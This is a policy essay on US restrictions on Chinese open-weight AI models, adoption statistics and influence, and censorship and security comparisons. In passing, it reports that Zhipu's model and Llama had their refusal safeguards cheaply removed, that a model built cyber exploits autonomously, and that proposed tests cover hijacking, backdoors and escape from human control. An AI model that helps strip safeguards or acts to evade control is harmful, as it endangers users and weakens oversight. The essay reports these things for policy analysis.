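The clearest restriction so far is an order that the Department of Homeland Security made public in October 2026, telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they had. The order dates from months earlier, either 26 June according to Johnson (2026) in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, or 24 July according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

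The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. Agencies can ask for an exception if they have a compelling reason, such as a critical task they could not otherwise perform. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A law passed in December 2025 had already targeted DeepSeek in intelligence systems, and Cotton wrote in July that the Pentagon barred its staff and contractors from using it.

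Most of the department's reasons, such as servers in China, the collection of personal data and security flaws in the iPhone app, apply to DeepSeek's app and online service, not to weights that an agency runs on its own computers. The department's main concern about the weights is that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That is enough reason for a tax office to avoid DeepSeek, because it has plenty of other models to choose from, but it would be a weak basis for banning private use.

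On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of malicious distillation. This resembles the advisory that officials had dropped in 2025, though the accusation is again about how the companies trained their models. Washington also imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies in October, but according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), those concerned an engineer accused of stealing intellectual property, not open models.

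In November the administration was considering a milder step. A Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), reports that officials had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, hoping to discourage the practice without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. As of early December, no general federal rule prevented an ordinary American company from downloading or hosting a Chinese open model.

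### The House committees' report

The fullest case for treating Chinese models like Huawei's equipment comes from Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models, and published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, present five findings:

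1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
2. Companies choose the models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best, and America has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help by supplying training data.
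4. China publishes open weights as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on them, and has begun to make money from that dependence.
5. The risks are increasing as the models become more capable, and ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

The evidence for the first two findings is good because much of it came from the companies themselves. According to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that customised Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, which is why such use is so hard to trace. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its Composer 2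 model on one of Moonshot's, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

The committees based their claim that America has no competitive alternative on a ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The claim became less true two weeks later, when Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

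The committees offer better evidence of China's intentions than Meta or OpenAI did. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who recommended combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But the strategy can fail, and DoorDash is not tightly locked in to the Chinese models it uses. It said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

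As evidence of growing risks, the committees cite Zhipu's newest open-weight model. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at about the level of the Claude Mythos preview that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The committees also cite a People's Liberation Army tender that required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility. The Zhipu finding is serious. The tender shows that open models help China's army, but it is weak evidence of danger to Airbnb, just as Lockheed Martin's use of Llama did not make Llama dangerous to its other users.

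The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment to argue for acting early. A House committee warned about Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying from them, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment. The chairmen fear that AI models will be harder to remove, because people can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

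They are right that a model is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower, but DoorDash's answers suggest that it is often much easier to replace. A company that runs weights on American servers also does not depend on China for maintenance, and the committees accept that running models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The carriers ignored the warning about Huawei because they had no equally cheap supplier. An affordable American competitor in 2012 might therefore have achieved more than an earlier ban, which is a different lesson from the one the chairmen stress.

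The committees do want such a competitor. Their 12 recommendations fall under five headings: build the American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defences, impose costs on illicit extraction, and set durable rules with allies. They propose a national open-weight initiative, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product for buyers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. The ban on federal use would have a narrow waiver process. They do not propose to stop Airbnb from using Qwen, which is surprisingly moderate given the warnings in the foreword.

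### Testing every model alike

The Just Security essay proposes to regulate all capable models the same way. A model would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control before a company could offer it in the United States. Tests would continue afterwards, and a model that failed one could lose access to the market. The essay mentions several bodies that might do the testing, including an industry regulator proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and a network of auditors run by CAISI. China could hardly object in principle, because it already requires developers to show that their models meet its content rules before offering them to the public.

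Testing can distinguish between Chinese models, whereas a ban based on origin treats them all alike. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute examined Kimi K3 and found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models. The US government's standards institute, NIST, later judged Zhipu's new model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. A single rule for both would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

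But this system is poorly suited to open weights. Moonshot can publish a model before any American agency has seen it, so a test "before deployment" would mean a test before an American company hosted the model. If the model failed a later test, the only effect would be that the company had to stop hosting it.

The agency would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. The House committees cite an estimate that reducing the Zhipu model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost only $4,400. The agency would therefore learn little about what a hacker could do with the model by testing it as published. But if the agency removed the safeguards first, it would have to do the same to American open models, and Hossain and colleagues found that Llama's safeguards were easy to defeat too. An American model with the Zhipu model's hacking ability would fail the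 same test. Anyone who wants both equal testing and an American open model at the frontier has to accept that the test may block the American model.

The choice of tests matters just as much. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy, proposes setting standards for every model, American or foreign, and restricting those that fail. Tests would measure how easily an attacker can manipulate a model and check whether it has backdoors or is ideologically aligned with a foreign adversary. The former official believes no Chinese model so far would come close to passing.

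If that is right, a neutral test would have the same result as a ban. The ideological standard makes sense for a search engine or a school, where a model that denies the Tiananmen Square massacre could mislead people, but it matters much less for software that checks DoorDash's inventory. A single standard for all uses would exclude models from jobs where their faults are harmless, so different standards for different uses would be better.

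Testing would be fairly cheap. The former official estimates that a robust testing operation at CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year, a little over 1% of what Congress set aside to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. But money may not be the only obstacle. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The government can move much faster when its leaders want it to, as it did with the joint assessment of K3, which was published within days of the model's release.

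### What a restriction could reach

A ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, and nobody has a complete list of who has them. The government cannot always keep track of its own use of Chinese models. According to the Reuters story on disclosure, a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

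American hosting companies are the easiest to regulate. Few organisations can run K3 on their own machines, so a rule for cloud companies would affect most American businesses that use it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the Commerce Department could use its programme for foreign technology to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China. The department used this programme in June 2024 to ban the products of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of products, technology for internet-connected cars from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

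The Kaspersky case is a better precedent for banning Moonshot's online service than for banning its weights. The department objected to the privileged access that Kaspersky's software had to customers' computers, and antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker. By contrast, Moonshot cannot see or change a copy of K3 on an American server. If the weights contained a hidden backdoor, someone might still exploit it, but to justify a ban on that basis, officials would need evidence about the model itself as well as about Chinese law.

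K3's licence gives regulators another way to restrict its use. A company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large American host would therefore need a business relationship with Moonshot, and officials could prohibit that relationship without searching anyone's computers.

Small models would be much harder to control. A bank would probably obey a ban on running a small Qwen model because it has to answer to lawyers and regulators, but a criminal would not. The House committees describe attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would not have prevented these attacks. Restrictions can protect Americans from faults in software they use themselves,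 but do very little to protect them from attackers who use the same models.

Any rule would also need to define "Chinese model." Hugging Face used a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed, and Composer 2 combines Moonshot's base model with Anysphere's own training. The Homeland Security order is broad and covers products developed with DeepSeek's technology. If officials applied a definition that broad to the whole market, they would have to decide whether it covered an American model trained partly on Qwen's answers. Such training would be almost impossible to detect from the finished product.

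An AI bill of materials would help honest companies with this problem, though it would depend on every supplier telling the truth. A defence contractor forbidden to use Chinese models would need to know which products contained one whatever the tests showed, so the former official goes too far in arguing that labels would mean nothing without public test results. For an ordinary customer, though, a label without test results would mostly be a warning about China.

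### The cost to users and the benefit to closed labs

A general ban would affect some companies much more than others. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models, and DoorDash could quickly move most of its uses off Chinese models. A start-up that has fine-tuned a Chinese model and built its whole product on it would have much more to redo. Defenders could also be worse off, as Hugging Face would have been in July without access to GLM-5.2.

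These costs depend on what Americans could use instead. Ergo is cheaper than K3.1 Pro for some work, so some companies could now switch without paying more, though the choice would have been harder in July. This is a reason to build American models before widely restricting Chinese ones. Cotton would answer that developers won't build them without guaranteed customers. He may be right about government work, but American developers that didn't have to compete with Chinese models at home might become less competitive abroad.

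China might also retaliate. After the DeepSeek order, its commerce ministry accused Washington of discrimination and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also asked the United States to make good use of the two countries' new AI dialogue, so a wider ban could make it harder for them to cooperate on shared dangers.

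David Sacks believes closed labs are behind much of the pressure for restrictions. He wrote in July that the leading labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that the labs or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants action against distillation by Chinese companies. The Just Security essay calls such action an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open-source competitors.

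Closed labs do have a commercial motive for supporting a ban on Chinese models, but a ban that covered only those models would not give them the whole market, because it would also help Amazon, Nvidia and other American developers of open models. If the ban applied only to federal systems and power grids, closed labs would gain very little, since Airbnb and most start-ups could go on using Qwen. A ban on hosting the models would help closed labs far more, and the government would need correspondingly stronger evidence that the models were dangerous.

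## How widely Chinese open models are used, and whether use brings influence

Advocates of American open models and supporters of a ban both start from the popularity of Chinese open models. *The ATOM Report*, published in April 2026 and updated in May, provides the fullest measure of that popularity. Its figures leave little doubt that people use Chinese open models more than American ones. But the size of the lead depends heavily on the counting method, and the lead matters to the argument about influence only if China benefits from it.

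### What the ATOM Report counts

Lambert and Brand track models that generate text, leaving out image generators and the small models that search systems use to compare documents. They assign each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters, and they measure use in three ways:

- Downloads from Hugging Face. Every request for a model's files counts, whether a person or a program makes it.
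- Derivatives on Hugging Face whose creators name a tracked model as the base. A derivative needs more than five downloads to count, and copies that someone has only converted to run on a home computer do not count.
- Traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, for the ten most used open models each month.

By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times in total, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models. A year earlier, American models had led Chinese models by 177 million downloads to 97 million. Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023. Their share of measured OpenRouter traffic rose from about 3% to 73% in the fourteen months to January 2026.

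Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads, about 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese models combined had roughly 200 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama alone. China's lead in downloads therefore depends on Alibaba, and it would shrink quickly if Alibaba stopped publishing small models.

### Figures since the spring

Hugging Face published new download counts in August. Qwen models had about 2.045 billion downloads on the site in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) by CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Alibaba advertised more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) reported this as the total for the past six months, while CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total that includes other platforms, such as the Chinese site ModelScope. The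 Hugging Face counts are better for comparing the three companies because they all come from the same site.

The number of Qwen derivatives is also still growing. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 from the August report, 2.6 times Meta's total, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. By 30 November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's autumn report. That is about 170 a day since August, close to the earlier pace but not faster. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, probably using a looser definition. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives but over 200,000 models with a Qwen tag.

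American models have regained some attention. 凤凰网 reports 2.44 million downloads for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for Meta's new Muse-Glimmer-30B. Inkling-2-Mini, from Thinking Machines, received 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest start by any Western model on Hugging Face. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 in its first month. A like may only mean that someone has bookmarked the page.

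Chinese models seem to handle about half of OpenRouter's traffic. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that they processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in one week of late November, their 30th week in a row in the lead. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, gives 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in one week of October. That ratio of more than four to one is unreliable, because the two figures leave 66 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens unaccounted for. They probably cover only the top-ranked models and miss American models further down the list.

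### How the method changes the lead

The most careful count of downloads gives China a much smaller lead. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover every kind of model. They counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. To measure recent use, they also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

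They added the last rule because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, vLLM, a popular program for running models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model during its routine software tests. Automated downloads therefore inflate the totals of both Alibaba and American companies, which published most of the early models.

Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models received 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. More than half of downloads went to models from unaffiliated individuals or international online groups. Many of these were adapted or compressed versions of a larger company's model, so Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit each download to the developer of the base model instead.

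The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table from the same project in which China has 44.2% of downloads and the United States 27.9%. The table's total is about 6 billion downloads, nearly three times the number in the paper, so it must include repeat downloads. Unaffiliated users also have a much smaller share in the table, which suggests that it credits downloads to the developers of base models. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. All these counts put China ahead, but its margin over the United States ranges from about one percentage point to sixteen.

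It is reasonable to credit the base developer when measuring Alibaba's reach, since someone who downloads a compressed Qwen model is still using Qwen. But the people who compress and adapt models also have some power, and Hugging Face thinks they now determine much of what ordinary users can run. If a popular volunteer stopped converting Qwen models and started converting Google's Gemma, many users would probably switch too, without caring where either model came from.

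### What no download count can show

Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. A bank can download a model from Hugging Face once and copy it to a thousand servers, and cloud companies do much the same. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27% of the measured OpenRouter traffic by January without a comparable number of downloads.

Download counts can overstate how much small models are used, because a developer can fetch one in seconds and testing systems fetch the same one repeatedly. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. The median model downloaded from Hugging Face in 2025 had only 406 million parameters. Models that size can tag or search documents, but they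 are a weak foundation for a national industry.

Lambert and Brand's argument that the different measures of use agree with one another holds for countries but not for companies. Qwen dominates downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had 58% of the measured OpenRouter traffic in January. Someone worried about dependence on Chinese suppliers would therefore reach different conclusions about which supplier matters most, depending on the measure.

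The national totals also don't show where the users are. Hugging Face found that people typically use models most in the region that produced them, so part of China's lead must come from Chinese developers using Chinese models. That may be good for Chinese industry, but it gives China no influence abroad. Counting the missing ModelScope downloads would increase the Chinese total, but probably also the share of it that comes from inside China.

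Many downloaded models are never used in products. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed models.

### Comparing models of the same size

Lambert and Brand try to correct for the advantage of small models with the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. It compares a new model with popular models of similar size at the same age:

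RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C10(b, t)

Here D(m, t) is the number of downloads that model m had t days after release, and C10(b, t) is the number that the tenth most downloaded model in m's size class, b, had at the same age. A score above 1 means the new model has more downloads than the tenth-place model had at that age. Using tenth place instead of the average keeps one or two very popular models from setting the standard.

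Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had about 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The reference figure for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8 (2.4 million divided by 500,000). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had only slightly more downloads after 30 days, 2.7 million, but it scored 13.1 because few models of its size get close to that many. After 180 days its score was 20.3.

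Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored 14.9 at 30 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.5. Another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5, scored higher than both at 30 days, with 20.2, but fell to 7.4 by day 90. A later version, GLM-5.3, scored 3.39 after a week, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. GLM-5 had scored 5.9 at that age with fewer downloads, so the baseline used to score downloads had probably risen.

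RAM still has the faults of download counts. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads 90 days after release, but 16 million in the list of the most popular models from 23 May 2026. The model may have become popular late, or some company's servers may have begun downloading it automatically, and the counts don't show which happened.

That list is useful in another way, because it shows the most downloaded models in each size class over their whole lives:

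| Parameters | Leading American model | Downloads (millions) | Leading Chinese model | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Gemma 3 1B | 36.5 | Qwen3-0.6B | 108 |
| 1–5 billion | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6 | Qwen3-VL-2B | 206.8 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 | Qwen2.5-7B | 133.8 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 68.3 | Qwen2.5-14B | 37.6 |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.3 |
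| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 37.8 | Qwen3-235B | 4.4 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1's nearest rival, Llama 3.1 405B | 20.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 |

American models lead in four of the seven classes, which span 7 billion to 250 billion parameters. The Llama models date from 2024 and have had longer to collect downloads, so their positions mostly reflect past popularity. Gpt-oss beat its Chinese rivals in the table even though it came out in August 2025, later than most of them. OpenAI designed the larger version to run on a single high-end GPU, which probably helped. Its success suggests that an American company can win users quickly with one well-chosen model, even when Chinese companies lead overall.

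### The claim that 80% of start-ups use Chinese models

The most repeated statistic in the debate is the 80% figure that Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, gave to The Economist in 2025. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports his later clarification that only 20% to 30% of the start-ups that approached his firm used open models, and about 80% of those used Chinese ones. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* instead presents the figure as an estimate that nearly 80% of new AI start-ups build on Chinese open models.

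The share of all applicants using Chinese open models was therefore between 16% (80% of 20%) and 24% (80% of 30%). The popular version of the claim overstates this share by a factor of three to five. The corrected figure covers only companies seeking money from one investor in Silicon Valley. It is one partner's estimate, not a survey result, and it doesn't measure how much of each product depended on the Chinese model.

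Ramaswamy and Perault, who work at Andreessen Horowitz, were roughly right to limit the claim to developers who build with open tools, but they applied it to all such developers, not just those at start-ups pitching to the firm. *China’s open-source AI models represent structural shifts to global AI economy*, from Pakistan's state news agency, APP, also limits the claim to start-ups that use open models, but then calls the result a structural shift in the world economy.

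The corrected claim still supports part of the case for American open models. A start-up that needed an open model in 2025 would usually have chosen a Chinese one. According to Andreessen Horowitz's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026), every competitive open coding model tested by Sourcegraph, an American company that makes tools for programmers, traced back to a Chinese lab. That was in January 2026, before Thinking Machines released Inkling or Amazon released Ergo. But most of Casado's applicants used no open model, so the applicants relied on American companies for AI far more often than on Alibaba.

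Closed models remain important even among developers who like open ones. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both kinds. On Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙's article *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* on a Chinese financial news site. OpenRouter gives a different impression, partly because its customers are unusual. Longpre and colleagues did not use its data because it offers few models to a limited group of users and overrepresents models that are hard to get elsewhere.

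### How easily users leave

The influence argument assumes that developers find it hard to abandon a model once they have built on it. Llama is the best test of this, because Meta held the position that its executives warned China would take. Llama's share of the OpenRouter traffic that Lambert and Brand could measure fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, as users switched to other models after the disappointing Llama 4.

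One would expect OpenRouter customers to abandon Llama, because they can switch models within hours. People who fine-tune models did not abandon it so completely. Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44% in August 2024 to about a tenth by May 2025. Llama and Google's Gemma then each held roughly that share until March 2026 despite few new releases, so a model can keep some of its users long after better ones appear.

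Companies with complicated products may take longer to switch models than either group. DoorDash, for example, estimated that replacing its most deeply embedded model would take six months. That is still fast compared with changing the width of railway tracks, a standard that can take decades to replace. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model usually peaks almost at once and that engagement lasts about six weeks on average, which makes it hard to think of any particular version as permanent infrastructure.

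Chinese companies cannot hold users easily either. DeepSeek had up to 75.6% of the measured traffic in June 2025 but 31.1% seven months later, by which time Xiaomi had risen from almost nothing to 27.2%. Chu found models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent in the top five in October 2026. An advocate of American models could rightly point out that users who left one Chinese company often went to another, so China kept its lead as a country and the United States can't just wait for DeepSeek to lose users. But China probably kept its lead because several of its companies kept offering good models at low prices. Using DeepSeek makes it no harder to switch to an American model than to Xiaomi's.

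Prices are another test of influence, because a supplier can charge more when its customers cannot easily switch. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its price for a model's output by 2.3 to 4.6 times, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. DeepSeek still led OpenRouter in October and November. Its customers may have stayed because switching was difficult, or because DeepSeek was still cheap. Anyone with the weights can also host the model and undercut the developer, which limits such increases.

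### What use brings China

Even if Chinese developers have not locked users in, they might still benefit while people use their models. The benefits could come through money, chips, software tools, technical standards or the spread of Chinese political values.

Chinese developers have difficulty collecting money for the use of their open models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for the models that congressional investigators found them using. Developers also charge paying customers little. 凤凰网 gives a list price of $4.40 per million tokens of output for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so Z.ai has to sell more than eleven times as much text to earn the same amount. On a software engineering test, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. These low prices explain much of the Chinese models'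 popularity, but they also mean that a large share of tokens can be a small share of revenue. New licences that require large hosts to pay, like the one for Kimi K3, may eventually change this.

Influence over chip sales would be more valuable. If Chinese models ran best on Huawei's chips, as Aaron Levie of Box feared, popular models could help sell those chips. Hugging Face reports that Chinese developers have begun to release models with explicit support for Chinese chips, but that most models are still optimised for Nvidia's. According to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's autumn figures, about half of the leading models come with no information about their training hardware. Nvidia's hardware trained 41.6% of all the leading models, up from 40.8% in June, and more than four fifths of those whose training hardware is known. Chinese companies may have political reasons not to disclose which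 chips they use, and training hardware is a poor guide to which chips customers buy. Even so, a year of Chinese success in open models has not visibly hurt Nvidia.

China has gained more influence over how engineers build models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reported in early 2026 that DeepSeek was the most followed organisation on the site and that the most popular papers there came largely from ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and the Qwen team. Engineers who read these papers will try their methods, and toolmakers will want their software to run new Qwen models on the day they are released. Alibaba and DeepSeek gain free testing, useful improvements and a reputation that helps them recruit. However, American companies can use the same papers and tools, so this influence gives Chinese companies little exclusive advantage.

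Standards have mostly come from companies that do not lead in open models, and two of the most important came from American companies. OpenAI created a request format for its closed models that many programs for running open models accept, as does DeepSeek's own online service. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. 凤凰网 reports that software for agents, tools and this protocol made up about 20% of the new applications that Hugging Face could classify in the first nine months of 2026, up from 3% in 2024. China could still set a standard in future, but OpenAI was wrong to treat the most widely adopted models as the source of the standards that others follow.

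Political values could spread only where a model's answers touch on politics, and a large share of business use does not.

### Who profits from products built on Chinese weights

American companies have built valuable products on Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot and sells it to programmers through Cursor. They pay Anysphere, which owns the product and knows the customers. Moonshot gets some publicity and perhaps a licence fee. Thinking Machines likewise built Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models, entirely on open weights.

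CIW's main example is Airbnb. It reports that the company's AI system cut the average time to resolve a customer's problem from nearly three hours to six seconds and reduced the need for human support by 15%. CIW takes this as proof that Chinese models are good enough for a major company. Airbnb runs most of its AI on American models, so this gives the Chinese model Qwen too much credit, though Airbnb kept the savings whichever model produced them.

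American products built on Qwen are the strongest evidence against the assumption that the country producing a model captures most of its value. As with Linux, the largest profits may go to whoever uses the software well. The United States has more of the cloud companies, software firms and investors that can turn a free model into a business than any other country. It may therefore gain more from Qwen than China gains from American users, and Alibaba's spending on the model could be seen as a subsidy to American start-ups.

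American companies benefit from building on Chinese open models, but this is only partly reassuring. Anysphere depends on Moonshot or another developer to publish a better base model next year. Large Chinese companies can also build on Qwen, and they are closer to its developers. Profits are also only one kind of national advantage. Airbnb's savings would not reassure someone who thinks that popular models give a government political leverage, though that person would still need an example of a government that had used such leverage.

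### How other countries see the contest

South Korea is the clearest example of a country between American and Chinese suppliers. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article, reports a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. The newspaper has an interest in the result, but it attributes the figures to the Korean study, which Korean newspapers had also covered.

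| Origin of the base model | 2023 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.2% | 49.3% |
| United States | 79.5% | 35.9% |

South Korean base models accounted for another 14.9% in 2026. Qwen alone had 46.8%, more than Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and the leading Korean models combined. China's share was 22% in 2025, so most of the change happened within about a year. These figures count uploads, including experiments that may never be used, but they show that developers in a close American ally had no strong objection to Chinese models.

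South Korea is a good place to look for signs that use brings China political influence, because developers there have chosen Qwen. So far as its decisions show, this has not brought the government any closer to Beijing on AI, and it has moved to reduce its dependence. It selected LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud and two other companies to build competitive Korean models, according to Hugging Face. In March 2026 the country also announced a data centre partnership with Reflection AI, an American start-up that promises open-weight models. However, the government hasn't persuaded many developers to choose Korean models.

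Singapore has been similarly practical. Its national programme for models in Southeast Asian languages, SEA-LION, has released versions based on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Open models appeal to small countries in large part because they make it possible to change suppliers, and a country that permanently chose one side would lose that ability.

Cost seems to matter more than loyalty in poorer countries too. APP attributes the spread of Chinese models among public bodies in Southeast Asia and companies in Latin America to cost rather than ideology. The article was written from Beijing and gives little evidence of how far the models have spread. In Mozilla's survey, South America and Western Europe were the only regions where more developers used closed models than open ones.

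Few of these countries seem to share the view, common among American advocates, that choosing an open model means choosing between democratic and authoritarian technology. They want models that are cheap, handle their languages and keep working after a dispute with the supplier's government. The US government's decision in June 2026 to bar foreigners from Anthropic's best models, though soon reversed, gave them a reason to worry about American suppliers as well. A cheap American open model that was good at Korean or Indonesian would probably win many of their developers, but they could leave it as easily as they left Llama.

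## How Chinese and American open models compare in censorship, security and safeguards

A South Korean start-up that chooses Qwen because it is cheap has little reason to care where the model comes from unless Chinese models behave differently from American ones. Critics say Chinese models repeat the Chinese government's views, are less secure, may contain hidden harmful behaviour, and help with dangerous requests that American models refuse. The evidence about political content is by far the strongest. But most of the tests compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer would be better off with an American open model.

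### What running a model locally changes

Warnings about Chinese AI often mix up data risk and model risk. Data risk is the chance that a developer, or a government with power over it, will obtain what users type. Model risk is the chance that the model will give a slanted answer, write faulty code or help a criminal.

People who use DeepSeek's app face both risks because it sends their prompts to servers in China. Running the weights on their own computers removes most of the data risk, since the weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data anywhere. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes Nathan Lambert making this point.

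The software around the weights can still leak data. HiddenLayer's *Exposing the Security Risks of DeepSeek-R1* warns about a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets program files packaged with a model run on the user's machine. Users can leave the setting off or read the files first. Agents are harder to secure because a fault in the model can leak data through the emails they send or the web pages they open.

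Running a model locally doesn't change what it learned. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek-R1 censors answers about China even when people run it locally.

### What CAISI has tested

Supporters of restrictions rely heavily on CAISI, the government's testing body. CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank, writes that CAISI's five reports on Chinese open-weight models found "significant security vulnerabilities and deep ideological alignment" with the Communist Party. Individually, the reports cover much less than that:

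| Chinese models | Published | Behaviour tested | American models compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Political content, hijacking, harmful requests | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 (closed); gpt-oss (open) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Political content | GPT-5 (closed) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None, only ability and cost | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 (closed) |
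| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hijacking, harmful requests | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 to 4.8 (closed) |
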